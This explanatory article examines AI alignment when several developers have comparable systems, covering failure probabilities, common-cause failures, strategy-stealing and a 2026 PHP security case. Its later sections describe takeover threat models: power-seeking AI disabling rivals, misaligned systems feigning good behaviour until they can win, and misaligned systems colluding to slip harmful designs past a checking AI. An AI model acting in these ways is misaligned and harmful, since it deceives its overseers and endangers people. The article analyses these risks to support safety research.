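# AI alignment when many competing developers have comparable systems

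## What it means for capability to be spread across developers

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what the people who build and use them legitimately intend. Research on it developed around a simple picture in which one organisation builds one very capable system and the outcome depends on how that system behaves. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that most alignment methods in use still assume a single powerful system. In late 2026, however, several companies sell systems of roughly equal ability, others follow some months behind, and the systems increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. People disagree about whether this makes misalignment more or less dangerous, partly because they are counting different things.

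### Models, agents and the people they act for

A developer is an organisation that trains its own advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or China's Moonshot AI. Training produces a model, which is a fixed set of numbers (the weights) that determines how the system responds to any input. The developer can run the same weights on many machines at once, and each running instance is a copy. A copy becomes an agent when it acts through tools towards a goal, for example by browsing the web, running code or making payments. The person or organisation on whose behalf it acts is its principal. Suppose a travel firm uses an agent built on an OpenAI model to negotiate room rates with a hotel, which uses an agent built on a Google DeepMind model. The two agents run on different developers' models, and their principals, the travel firm and the hotel, have opposing interests over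 the price.

A system is aligned when it reliably does what its developer and principal legitimately intend, within limits that protect others. An agent that defrauds a hotel because a travel firm told it to is therefore not aligned, even though it is obedient. The term describes one system at a time, and aligned systems may still behave badly as a group. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security among interacting agents "non-compositional", meaning that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system together. They trace this to private information, networks that amplify small disturbances, and shared environments through which agents affect each other. They also say that an overseer who reads every message may still be unable to tell harmful coordination from ordinary traffic.

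### Unipolar and multipolar

In this literature, the distinction between one dominant power and several goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a chapter to the alternative, multipolar scenarios. In current usage, an outcome is unipolar if one system or project has a decisive lead, and multipolar if several have comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

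Bostrom's note also describes a trade-off that later writers keep returning to. A singleton can solve coordination problems, especially arms races, that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas a failing state among many can lose ground to its neighbours, lose people to emigration, or copy what works elsewhere. His examples are human societies, so the claim that AI systems would restrain one another in the same way needs a separate argument.

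The number of agents does not determine whether a world is multipolar. Bostrom allows that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents, as a democratic world republic would. He also says one could form if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to accept the same values. By that reasoning, three rival developers would look multipolar but be close to a single power in practice if their models had all picked up the same unintended goal.

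Writers on geopolitics use "multipolar" differently. When Chatham House, the London policy institute, foresees a "multipolar" AI industry, it means that more countries may build competitive AI sectors, driven by defence spending and fear of depending on the US or China. Even then, most AI use could still depend on models from one or two developers.

### Four ways of counting

Asking how many advanced AI systems there are invites at least four different answers.

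One way to measure how widely capability is spread is to count developers, since they decide how much to spend on safety and when to release, and regulators can address them. Counting models gives a larger number, because each developer sells several. In October 2026, for instance, the five top-scoring models on one widely used index came from just two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Published lists can inflate the number further by including separate tests of the same model. A table of model scores kept by the research group Epoch AI lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 once under its own name and again under the name of Fireworks, a company that hosts it. The table also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 several times, with different allowances for reasoning.

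Running copies are far more numerous, and they are the easiest to mistake for diversity. A million copies of one model all have the same weights, so if an unusual input triggers a flaw in one copy, it can trigger the same flaw in every copy that receives it.

Independent lines of training are the remaining thing to count, and the hardest. Five companies may take the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify), adjust it and sell it under five brands. The five products share one lineage, so a fault in the original may survive in all of them. Independence is also a matter of degree. Two developers who never share weights may still train on much the same web text, or train one model on the outputs of another. Either could lead to correlated failure, in which systems fail on the same occasions more often than they would by chance.

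Much confusion comes from using one of these counts in an argument that depends on another. Claims about commercial rivalry depend on the number of developers. The claim that AI systems will catch each other's mistakes depends on having separate lineages, and running more copies of one model does not add any. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents copied from one base model have an advantage in working together because there is less misalignment within the group. This helps a principal who wants a team to finish a job, but it is a drawback for anyone relying on one of those copies to object to what the others are doing.

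### The patchwork picture

*Distributional AGI Safety* concerns capability spread across agents, which readers often confuse with rivalry between developers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do any task humans routinely perform. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general. Their example is a report on a company's finances that no single agent could have produced. A coordinating agent takes the request and assigns one agent to search for news and filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and another to run code to find the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary.

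At a larger scale, the same process needs agents with complementary skills, common protocols for finding and instructing each other, and customers who prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive generalist. General ability might build up slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. It could emerge without anyone intending it, and there may be no clear moment when it arrives. The authors therefore suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no single member could, across a wide enough range of fields.

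Part of their case is out of date. They argued that individual models were patchy, and most at the time could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their argument from cost has held up better, though it may not favour specialists. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matches its earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. If cheap generalists keep improving at that rate, customers may have little reason to combine specialist models.

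Rivalry concerns who controls the systems, while the patchwork hypothesis concerns where the ability resides. Either rivalry or a patchwork can exist without the other, since one developer could run an entire patchwork from copies of its own model, and three rivals could each own a system that is general by itself and never connect them. Both are present when agents from competing developers trade and delegate within one network. No developer can then test the whole network before release, because each holds only a part of it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, competition within the network may shift business from safer agents to less safe ones. They still want every agent to be aligned individually as a condition of entering the market.

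### How close the developers are in late 2026

In three weeks in late 2026, the lead on the Intelligence Index passed from Anthropic to Google and back. The index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. When the firm introduced a harder version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, five points above its predecessor, or about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

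Google's example also shows how fast a developer can recover. On 3 September its best public model ranked tenth on the index, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described industry insiders wondering whether the company could still catch up. By the end of the month it had Argon, which scored 23 points higher than Google's previous model in the same class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

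How close the developers are depends on the test, however. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the September version of the index but were seven points apart on the October version, which relies mostly on private questions or held-out answers. Leads also differ by field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put that model two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index but three points behind it on software. Scores are also an imperfect measure of ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a trial of six models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which hold the top two places on the general index.

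The open-weight models trail the top three, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of the gap in months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag of best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
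| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Semafor | August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In October, Artificial Analysis moved towards private questions, which widened the gap it measured from 3 points to 12. This is probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen.

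Public rankings also miss models that developers keep private. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points, although the model was unavailable at the time. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points with Fable 5 included and by one point without it. Argon and Carbon both went to selected users first, and Google was almost certainly training Argon while its public models were in tenth place. Outsiders can therefore establish that the released models are close, but it is much harder for them to know whether the best internal models are equally close.

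### Why it might not last

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay arguing for more attention to decentralised futures, concedes that most scenarios with rapid progress end up unipolar, because either a government takes control of the leading developers or one system escapes control. Neither route requires a large lead at the start.

Much of the worry concerns AI that does AI research. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one two months behind the other. If ability (on some suitable scale) doubles every year, the leader is about 12% ahead. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same two-month lead makes it four times as capable, even though the follower has not slowed down. The follower may shorten the delay by copying methods or hiring staff, but it has to do so faster than before.

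Whether such a lead becomes permanent depends on what the leader can do with it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two power-seeking AI systems, of which the first tries to disable the second before the second has built a defence. Let AT be the time the first needs to prepare its attack, DT the time the second needs to prepare its defence, and LT the lag between them. The outcome is unipolar if

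AT < LT + DT.

If an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 20, the second system survives a lag of 30 days, because the lag and the defence total 50 days, less than the attack takes. It does not survive a lag of 45 days, because the total is then 65. The time each system takes to become powerful doesn't affect the result, because it is the same for both. In one of the paper's illustrations, where the lag is months and attacks and defences take days, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%.

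The simple model's assumptions bias its result somewhat. It has only two systems, the leader attacks as soon as it can, an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds, and nobody bargains. The paper lists these assumptions and relaxes some of them. Still, a lead of a few weeks can be harmless or decisive depending on how quickly anyone can exploit it, and no benchmark measures that speed.

Bostrom also describes slower routes. A multipolar world might go through a second technological transition that gives one party a decisive advantage, or its members might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. The present balance could therefore be temporary. But developers are training and releasing systems under it now, and while it lasts, the effect of their number on safety depends on whether their systems fail separately or all together, what happens when agents that serve different principals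 interact, and who can oversee systems that no single developer controls.

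## How the number of systems changes the odds of failure

Each additional developer adds a system that might do harm but might also help prevent it. Whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on how many systems have to fail before the harm occurs. That number varies by the kind of harm, so there is no general answer to whether many systems are safer than one.

### Weakest links and best shots

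Economists faced the same problem with public goods, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes as goods that are available to all and that one person can use without leaving less for others. They usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer analysed two other possibilities: the weakest link, where the smallest contribution sets the amount, and the best shot, where the largest one does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies these ideas to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. A city's safety may depend on the lowest point of a single wall or, if the city has several walls, perhaps only on the highest one.

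In AI, a weakest-link harm is one that occurs if any one system fails. Suppose a terrorist wants help making a dangerous virus and can ask five developers' models. Four refusals achieve nothing if the fifth model helps. A best-shot protection, on the other hand, holds as long as at least one system works. If five models each inspect a piece of software for a hidden flaw, and engineers follow up every report, it is enough for one model to find it. (The same arrangement is a weakest link for false alarms, because one mistaken model is enough to waste the engineers' time.)

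Other harms depend on the share of systems that fail. For example, the hospitals in a region might order their medicines through agents from five developers. If one developer's agents break down, the other hospitals can probably lend enough stock to cover the shortage, but they probably can't if three developers' agents break down in the same week.

The harm people worry about most, a misaligned system trying to seize power, is hard to classify. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay about futures with many AI systems, argues that the classification depends on the balance between attack and defence. If attacking is much easier, one misaligned system might take over by itself, which makes this a weakest-link harm. If defending is at least as easy, the harm depends on the share of systems that are aligned, because enough of them together can contain the rogue system and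 eventually shut it down. The essay compares this with human societies, which mostly stay safe and cooperative despite having a fair number of criminals. The balance could also differ between methods of attack, so other systems might be able to contain a rogue system on computer networks but not if it obtained a biological weapon.

### Five systems that fail independently

Suppose there are N systems, each of which fails with probability p over some fixed period, and that one system's failure tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all of them keep working is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one fails is

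1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that all of them fail is

p^N.

For harms that need at least k failures, the chance is the binomial sum

Σ C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^(N − i), for i from k to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i systems out of N.

If five systems each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails is 41%, the chance that three or more fail is 0.9%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.001%. Compared with having a single system, having five makes a harm about four times as likely if one failure is enough to cause it, about twelve times less likely if a majority must fail, and ten thousand times less likely if all five must fail.

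Adding systems raises the chance that at least one fails and lowers the chance that all of them fail. If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, and the chance that all fail is one in ten billion. Adding systems makes it less likely that most of them fail only if each system is more likely to work than to fail. If each has a 60% chance of failing, the chance that most fail is 68% with five systems and rises as more are added.

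The weakest-link formula also applies to developers' decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning agents, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Releasing the weights of a risky model would be an example. Each agent estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake, and with four agents the chance that at least one does is about half.

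Nobody in this example is greedy or careless. As the group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth while its most optimistic estimate gets further away, and the most optimistic member is the one who acts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the argument to AI developers and adds that even one careless developer could devastate the industry, for instance by causing an accident that makes the public distrust the others.

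### Adding a common cause

The very low figures so far depend on the assumption that the systems fail independently. Engineers who design safety equipment learned to distrust this assumption decades ago. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which may still be the most common approach. The model divides each component's failures into those that occur independently and those due to a shared cause that disables every component at once. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that are due to the shared cause.

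The same method works for the five AI systems. Suppose a common cause, such as a flaw in training data that all five developers used, makes every system fail with probability 0.05. To keep each system's total at 0.1, the independent probability q has to satisfy

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1,

which gives q ≈ 0.053. At least one system now fails with probability 1 − 0.95(1 − q)^5, and all five fail with probability 0.05 + 0.95q^5.

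| Outcome with five systems | Independent failures | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 41% | 27.5% |
| Three or more fail | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 5.0% |

In both columns, an average of half a system fails per period. Without changing that average, the common cause makes failures more likely to happen together, so the chance that at least one system fails drops by a third and the chance that all five fail rises five-thousandfold. All five systems work in 72.5% of periods with the common cause and 59% without it, so a good safety record could partly reflect a shared weakness that nobody has triggered yet.

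Adding systems that share the same flaw doesn't lower the chance that all of them fail. If the flaw has a 5% chance of making every system fail, that chance is still 5% with fifty systems. To lower it, someone has to remove the flaw or build a system that doesn't share it.

A beta of one half is high by engineering standards. Rausand and Lundteigen cite a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 that gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of component. But even a beta of 10% would put the chance that all five AI systems fail at 1%, a thousand times what it would be if they failed independently. Researchers have begun to measure how often real models fail together.

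The same arithmetic applies to safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes ten hypothetical techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time and any of which is enough to keep a system safe. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Five developers who all rely on the same techniques could therefore share the same weakness, even with many layers of protection between them.

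The beta-factor model is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since a shared cause may bring down only some of the systems. Rausand and Lundteigen describe an alternative from 1977, the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock reaches every component and each one fails with a certain probability. Suppose the flaw in the training data comes into play 10% of the time, twice as often as before, but makes each system fail with a probability of only one half. Each system's total chance of failure is still 10%. The chance that all five fail drops from 5% to 0.4%, but the chance that three or more fail is 5.6%, slightly higher than in the table. A partly shared flaw can therefore leave a best-shot protection fairly strong while harms that need only a majority of systems to fail remain no less likely.

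### Testing the other assumptions

Developers are unlikely to be equally reliable. Suppose four systems each fail 2% of the time and the fifth fails 42% of the time, so that the average is still 10%, and failures are again independent. The chance that at least one fails rises from 41% to 46.5%, while the chance that all fail falls to about one in 15 million. For a given average, equal reliability therefore gives the lowest risk of weakest-link harms and the highest risk that best-shot protections fail. Assuming equal reliability also obscures which improvements would help most. In this example, making the four good systems perfect would reduce the weakest-link risk only from 46.5% to 42%, whereas lowering the fifth system's failure rate to 10% would reduce it to 17%.

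p also probably does not stay fixed as N grows, because developers choose how much to spend on safety and may take account of what others do. In Varian's model, each agent weighs the benefit of a reliable system against the cost of its own effort. In the weakest-link case, no agent gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so reliability depends on the agent with the least to gain relative to its cost. A larger group is likely to include an agent with higher costs of effort, which makes the system less reliable. If the agents are identical, however, adding more does not change reliability in his model.

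With best-shot protections, only the agent with the most to gain makes an effort, and the others free ride on it. Five developers might then produce only one serious attempt at a protection, in which case p^N greatly overstates how safe people are. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be least common in weakest-link situations and most common in best-shot ones. The effect may be weaker among developers, who have other reasons to make their own models safe, such as keeping customers.

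Other pressures could raise or lower p. Rivalry may raise it, since competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But developers who know that several others face the same decision could become more careful. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how valuable a step should look before an agent takes it. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. The agents can therefore avoid the curse in principle, but only if they all understand the situation and hold back.

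The formulas also treat failure as all-or-nothing, so they ignore how many users each failure affects. If five developers share a market equally and each has a 10% chance of failing, the average share of users affected is 10%, the same as if one such developer served everyone. But the single developer has a 10% chance of failing all users at once, while five developers that fail independently would almost never all fail together. This is a benefit if society can recover more easily from several small failures than from one large one.

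Failures also differ in kind. A model that deletes a customer's files and a model that helps a terrorist have both failed, but we learn little about the danger of either by counting them as two failures out of five. And p depends on how often people try to make a system fail. If a model refuses 99.9% of requests for help with a virus, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds.

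The remaining assumption is that one system's failure does not cause or prevent another's. Reliability engineers treat cascades, in which one failure sets off the next, separately from common causes. Suppose five systems fail independently at first, but the first failure has a 10% chance of causing all the others to fail, perhaps because the failed system has planted faults in code they use. The chance that all five fail is then about 4%, close to the figure for the common cause. With ten systems it is about 6.5%. In this case, adding systems makes it more likely that all of them fail, whereas p^N predicts the opposite.

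One failure can also make others less likely if developers learn from a rival's accident. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* calls this a major advantage of having many systems, because developers have room to correct the next system after a bad early one. If one system controls everything, its builders have to get alignment right the first time. The essay also describes a danger that grows with time. Systems that spend resources on helping people may lose ground to systems that don't, so a population that begins mostly aligned could become less so, and p could rise even if it starts low.

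### The case for a multipolar outcome

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use attack and defence times to model whether one AI system will disable its rivals. They also argue that humanity should prefer that no system does. In their example, each new power-seeking system has only a 10% chance of being aligned. In a unipolar outcome, where only one system survives, humanity's chance of a good result is roughly the chance that this system is aligned, or 10%. In a multipolar outcome, where many systems survive, the law of large numbers implies that about 10% of them will be aligned, so people will have some powerful advocates.

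Some argue that humanity is better off with many AI systems than with one, for two reasons. First, humanity may survive as long as a "critical mass" of the systems is aligned, which could be far fewer than all of them. Second, even if most are misaligned, humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. The second reason assumes that such coalitions would form and hold together.

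The first depends on how large the critical mass has to be, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open. With five independent systems, the earlier figures apply with success and failure swapped. The chance that at least one system is aligned is 41%, so if one is enough, humanity's chance of being safe is about four times as high as in the unipolar case. If a majority has to be aligned, the chance is only 0.9%. In a very large population, the aligned share will be close to 10%, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether 10% is enough.

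The thought experiment also assumes that systems fail independently. If every developer uses the same alignment method, and it works either for all of them or for none, there is a 10% chance that all the systems are aligned and a 90% chance that none are. Those are the same odds as in the unipolar case, however many systems there are.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise a danger that a single system does not pose. Rival systems might fight long, destructive wars, and people could die in them even if many of the systems were aligned. They accept that if such conflict is likely enough, it would be safer to take a one-time risk on a single system. It is possible to put rough numbers on this. Let a be the chance that a single system is aligned, s the chance that enough systems are aligned in a multipolar world, and w the chance of a war that humanity doesn't survive. If war is equally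 likely whether or not enough systems are aligned, the multipolar outcome is safer when

(1 − w)s > a.

In the thought experiment, a, the chance that any one system is aligned, is 10%. If one aligned system out of five is enough, then s, the chance that enough systems are aligned, is 41%, and the multipolar outcome is safer unless the chance of a fatal war exceeds about 76%. Now suppose a is 90% and a majority of the five must be aligned. Then s is 99.1%, and a 10% chance of war is enough to make the single system safer. With the common cause from the table, a 6% chance is enough. If a single misaligned system can ruin everything, s is only 59%, and the single system is safer even with no risk of war. Having several systems therefore helps most when each one is unlikely to be aligned and a few aligned ones can protect everybody. Better alignment methods would reduce the benefit of having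 several systems, while the risk of conflict might stay the same.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour multipolar outcomes, but only once power-seeking systems exist. They point out that more projects would make humanity less likely to decide never to build such systems, and would make dangerous ones harder to detect and disable before release. More variety among the systems could stop any one of them from defeating all the rest, but it might also mean that a method that aligns one system does not work on another. For these reasons, they doubt that increasing the number of projects would make people safer overall.

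## Whether aligned systems can hold a misaligned one in check

Several AI systems are safer than one mainly if the aligned ones can protect people from the rest. The hope that they can resembles an old idea about states, the balance of power, in which a country that tries to dominate the others drives them into an alliance against it. For AI, the argument has five premises:

1. No system has a decisive lead over the rest.
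2. Enough of the systems, measured by the resources they control, are aligned.
3. Defence can keep up with attack when both sides have equal ability.
4. Misaligned systems do not unite against people.
5. People keep enough influence to direct the systems on their side.

If these premises all hold, a misaligned system that tries to take power will probably fail, and it may not try if it can foresee the result. But the argument depends on all five. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be only 33%. They are probably linked, though, since a system with a huge lead could also break through defences and dictate terms to people.

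### Leads and allies

The main objection to the first premise is that a small lead can grow quickly once AI systems do AI research. One reply is that the followers can combine. Four followers, each a quarter as capable as the leader, would match it if their abilities added up. Their chips and factories do add up, but insight does not combine in the same way. A hundred average chess players who vote on every move will usually lose to a world champion. So a coalition can probably contain a leader whose advantage lies in resources, but it may be unable to contain one that thinks of attacks no member would foresee.

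The second premise is hard to check because nobody can reliably count the aligned systems. A misaligned system that expects to lose a fight has a reason to behave well until it expects to win, so an apparent majority could shrink when people need it. Defenders of the premise can reply that the systems need not be perfectly aligned. A system whose goals are slightly wrong might still prefer a world run by people to one run by a rival with completely different goals. That seems plausible, but nobody knows how wrong a system's goals can be before it stops being a useful ally.

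### The strategy-stealing assumption

The most precise version of the balance-of-power argument is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, set out in 2019. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

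Christiano's argument also depends on copying. It goes roughly like this:

1. Aligned systems working for people control 90% of the world's resources, and one unaligned system controls 10%.
2. Divide the people's side into nine groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned system.
3. Whatever the unaligned system does to gain influence, each group can do something equivalent.
4. All ten parties then have the same prospects, so each can expect about 10% of the influence in the long run.
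5. The nine groups together keep about 90%.

The third step is the assumption itself. The argument from symmetry is older, and Christiano credits it to the researcher Jessica Taylor. His version concerns "flexible" influence, which people can decide how to use later. They therefore don't need to know what they want from the distant future, as long as they keep the power to choose.

If the assumption holds, the aligned systems can keep their share of resources by copying the unaligned system's strategy, without having to be cleverer than it or predict what it will do. If the unaligned system triples its wealth by investing in robot factories, the aligned systems can do the same. Its resources grow from 10 units to 30, theirs grow from 90 to 270, and it still holds 10% of the total.

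Christiano also gave reasons why the assumption may fail. The most basic is that alignment is difficult. If developers can align only their weaker systems, people using those systems may understand what the unaligned system is doing but be unable to copy it.

Some goals are also easier to pursue than human welfare. A system whose only goal is to expand can put everything it earns into expansion, whereas people also want food, comfort, a tolerable climate and some say in how things go. How much this matters depends on whether the disadvantage recurs. Suppose people devote only half of their 90% to the long term, and the unaligned system devotes all of its 10%. People's share of long-term investment drops to 82%, then stays there if both sides' investments grow at the same rate. Christiano regards people's weaker concern for the long term as a one-time disadvantage like this.

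A recurring disadvantage does more damage. If safety checks and the needs of its human principals limit the aligned side to 15% growth a year while the unaligned system grows by 20%, people's share falls from 90% to 79% after 20 years and 52% after 50. AI might speed up growth enough that this decline takes far less time.

Aligned systems could not respond to some other attacks in kind. For example, an unaligned system might release a virus that kills people, but the same virus would not harm the system because it has no body. Aligned systems would have to respond differently, perhaps by destroying its data centres, and this might be harder than releasing the virus. The unaligned system could also target people's air, food and water, which it doesn't need itself.

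The symmetry argument also concerns shares of resources, so it offers little protection against threats to destroy the resources themselves. A system with 10% of the world's resources might be able to destroy half of the total in a war. Its opponents could still have 90% of what was left and be much worse off than if they had given it resources to keep the peace. But if they always give in, they encourage further threats.

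### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Computer security is a natural test of the premise about defence, since both sides already use AI. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one hole, while defenders have to close them all. But defenders can inspect their own code before anyone else sees it and can ask software makers to fix flaws. In October 2026 they did this for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

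The flaws allowed an attacker to run code on almost any server using PHP, without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit funded by OpenAI. Google's Wiz security team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The biggest web hosts then received fixes privately before the public release on 21 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the secrecy largely held and that the mass hacks he had expected did not follow.

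Attackers did have some success. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to use the flaws four days before the release. The attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes attacks in four countries that compromised 24 firewalls. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests otherwise. Both could be right if most attempts failed.

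The case gives the premise some support, because defenders with widely available AI found the flaws and protected many of the most important servers in time. However, Calif used no special tools, so a competent attacker could have bought the same help. According to Whittaker, security researchers had noticed some of the flaws in 2024 and left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Calif's researchers, working with AI, turned them into working attacks. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also traces the problem to old flaws that maintainers had left in place. AI can therefore make a known and apparently harmless flaw dangerous, and that ability is equally useful to attackers.

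Finding a flaw is a best-shot protection, but repairing it is closer to a weakest-link one, because each unrepaired server stays open to attack even if the others are repaired. Better models will not help much if a server's owner never installs the fix. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and Whittaker expects repairs to continue for some time.

The case also does not show that the flaws were found because there were several developers. Two teams found them, but both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so their successes were not independent. Calif also thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model.

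A single case could not settle the matter. Suppose one theory predicts that defenders win 90% of such races and another predicts 50%. A win for the defenders multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by only 1.8. The sample is also biased, because attackers who find a flaw first have a strong incentive to keep it secret. The severity of this case was still in dispute in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. People directed both the attack and the defence, so we can learn little from the case about a misaligned system that chooses its own targets, and less about biological attacks, for which nobody can send out a repair overnight.

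### Whether misaligned systems would unite

Even if defence keeps up, the balance could fail if misaligned systems joined forces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently capable ones would. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

In Yudkowsky's example, one AI system wants to fill the universe with staples and another wants to fill it with paperclips. People ask the first to design a tiny machine and the second to check the design for traps, hoping that the checker will expose its rival. But the designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a harmful design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by approving the design. People can't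 join the bargain because they can't reason reliably about either system's code. Yudkowsky adds a version that needs less theory, in which the designer hides a new AI in the design and the checker can see that this AI would divide the universe between the two systems.

Systems with incompatible goals have something to bargain over, except in a special case. Suppose each system values winning the universe at 1, and values both its rival's victory and its own shutdown at 0. If the two overthrow people and toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5, which is better than being shut down. A system would be indifferent between the coin toss and shutdown only if it valued its rival's victory at −1, which would make the coin toss worth 0. Training two systems to compete on a task doesn't guarantee that they will value each other's success so negatively.

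*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the systems can read each other's code. The decisive advantage in its argument is communication. In its analogy, a tribe tries to play two rival colonial powers off against each other, but the powers talk to one another far more often than to the tribe. Each power learns what the tribe has offered the other, they make each other better offers, and they end up sharing the territory. Misaligned systems that could exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one might have the same advantage.

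There are historical examples on both sides. In eighteenth-century North America, Native nations bargained with Britain and France for decades and fought alongside each of them. They lost much of their leverage when Britain defeated France, so the balance between the two powers had protected them to some extent. A reply to the essay suggests that partly aligned AI systems might find it easiest to agree on protecting people, since they share that goal. The remaining systems might then form a coalition of convenience, like the Axis powers in the Second World War.

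Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion among AI systems by design. He argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He proposes having many different systems suggest answers and criticise each other's, and arranging their work so that a conspiracy would be hard to start and easy to break.

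| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plan survives | The plan fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different, sometimes opposed |
| Communication | Free | Only through a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and easy to observe | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Shared | Not shared |

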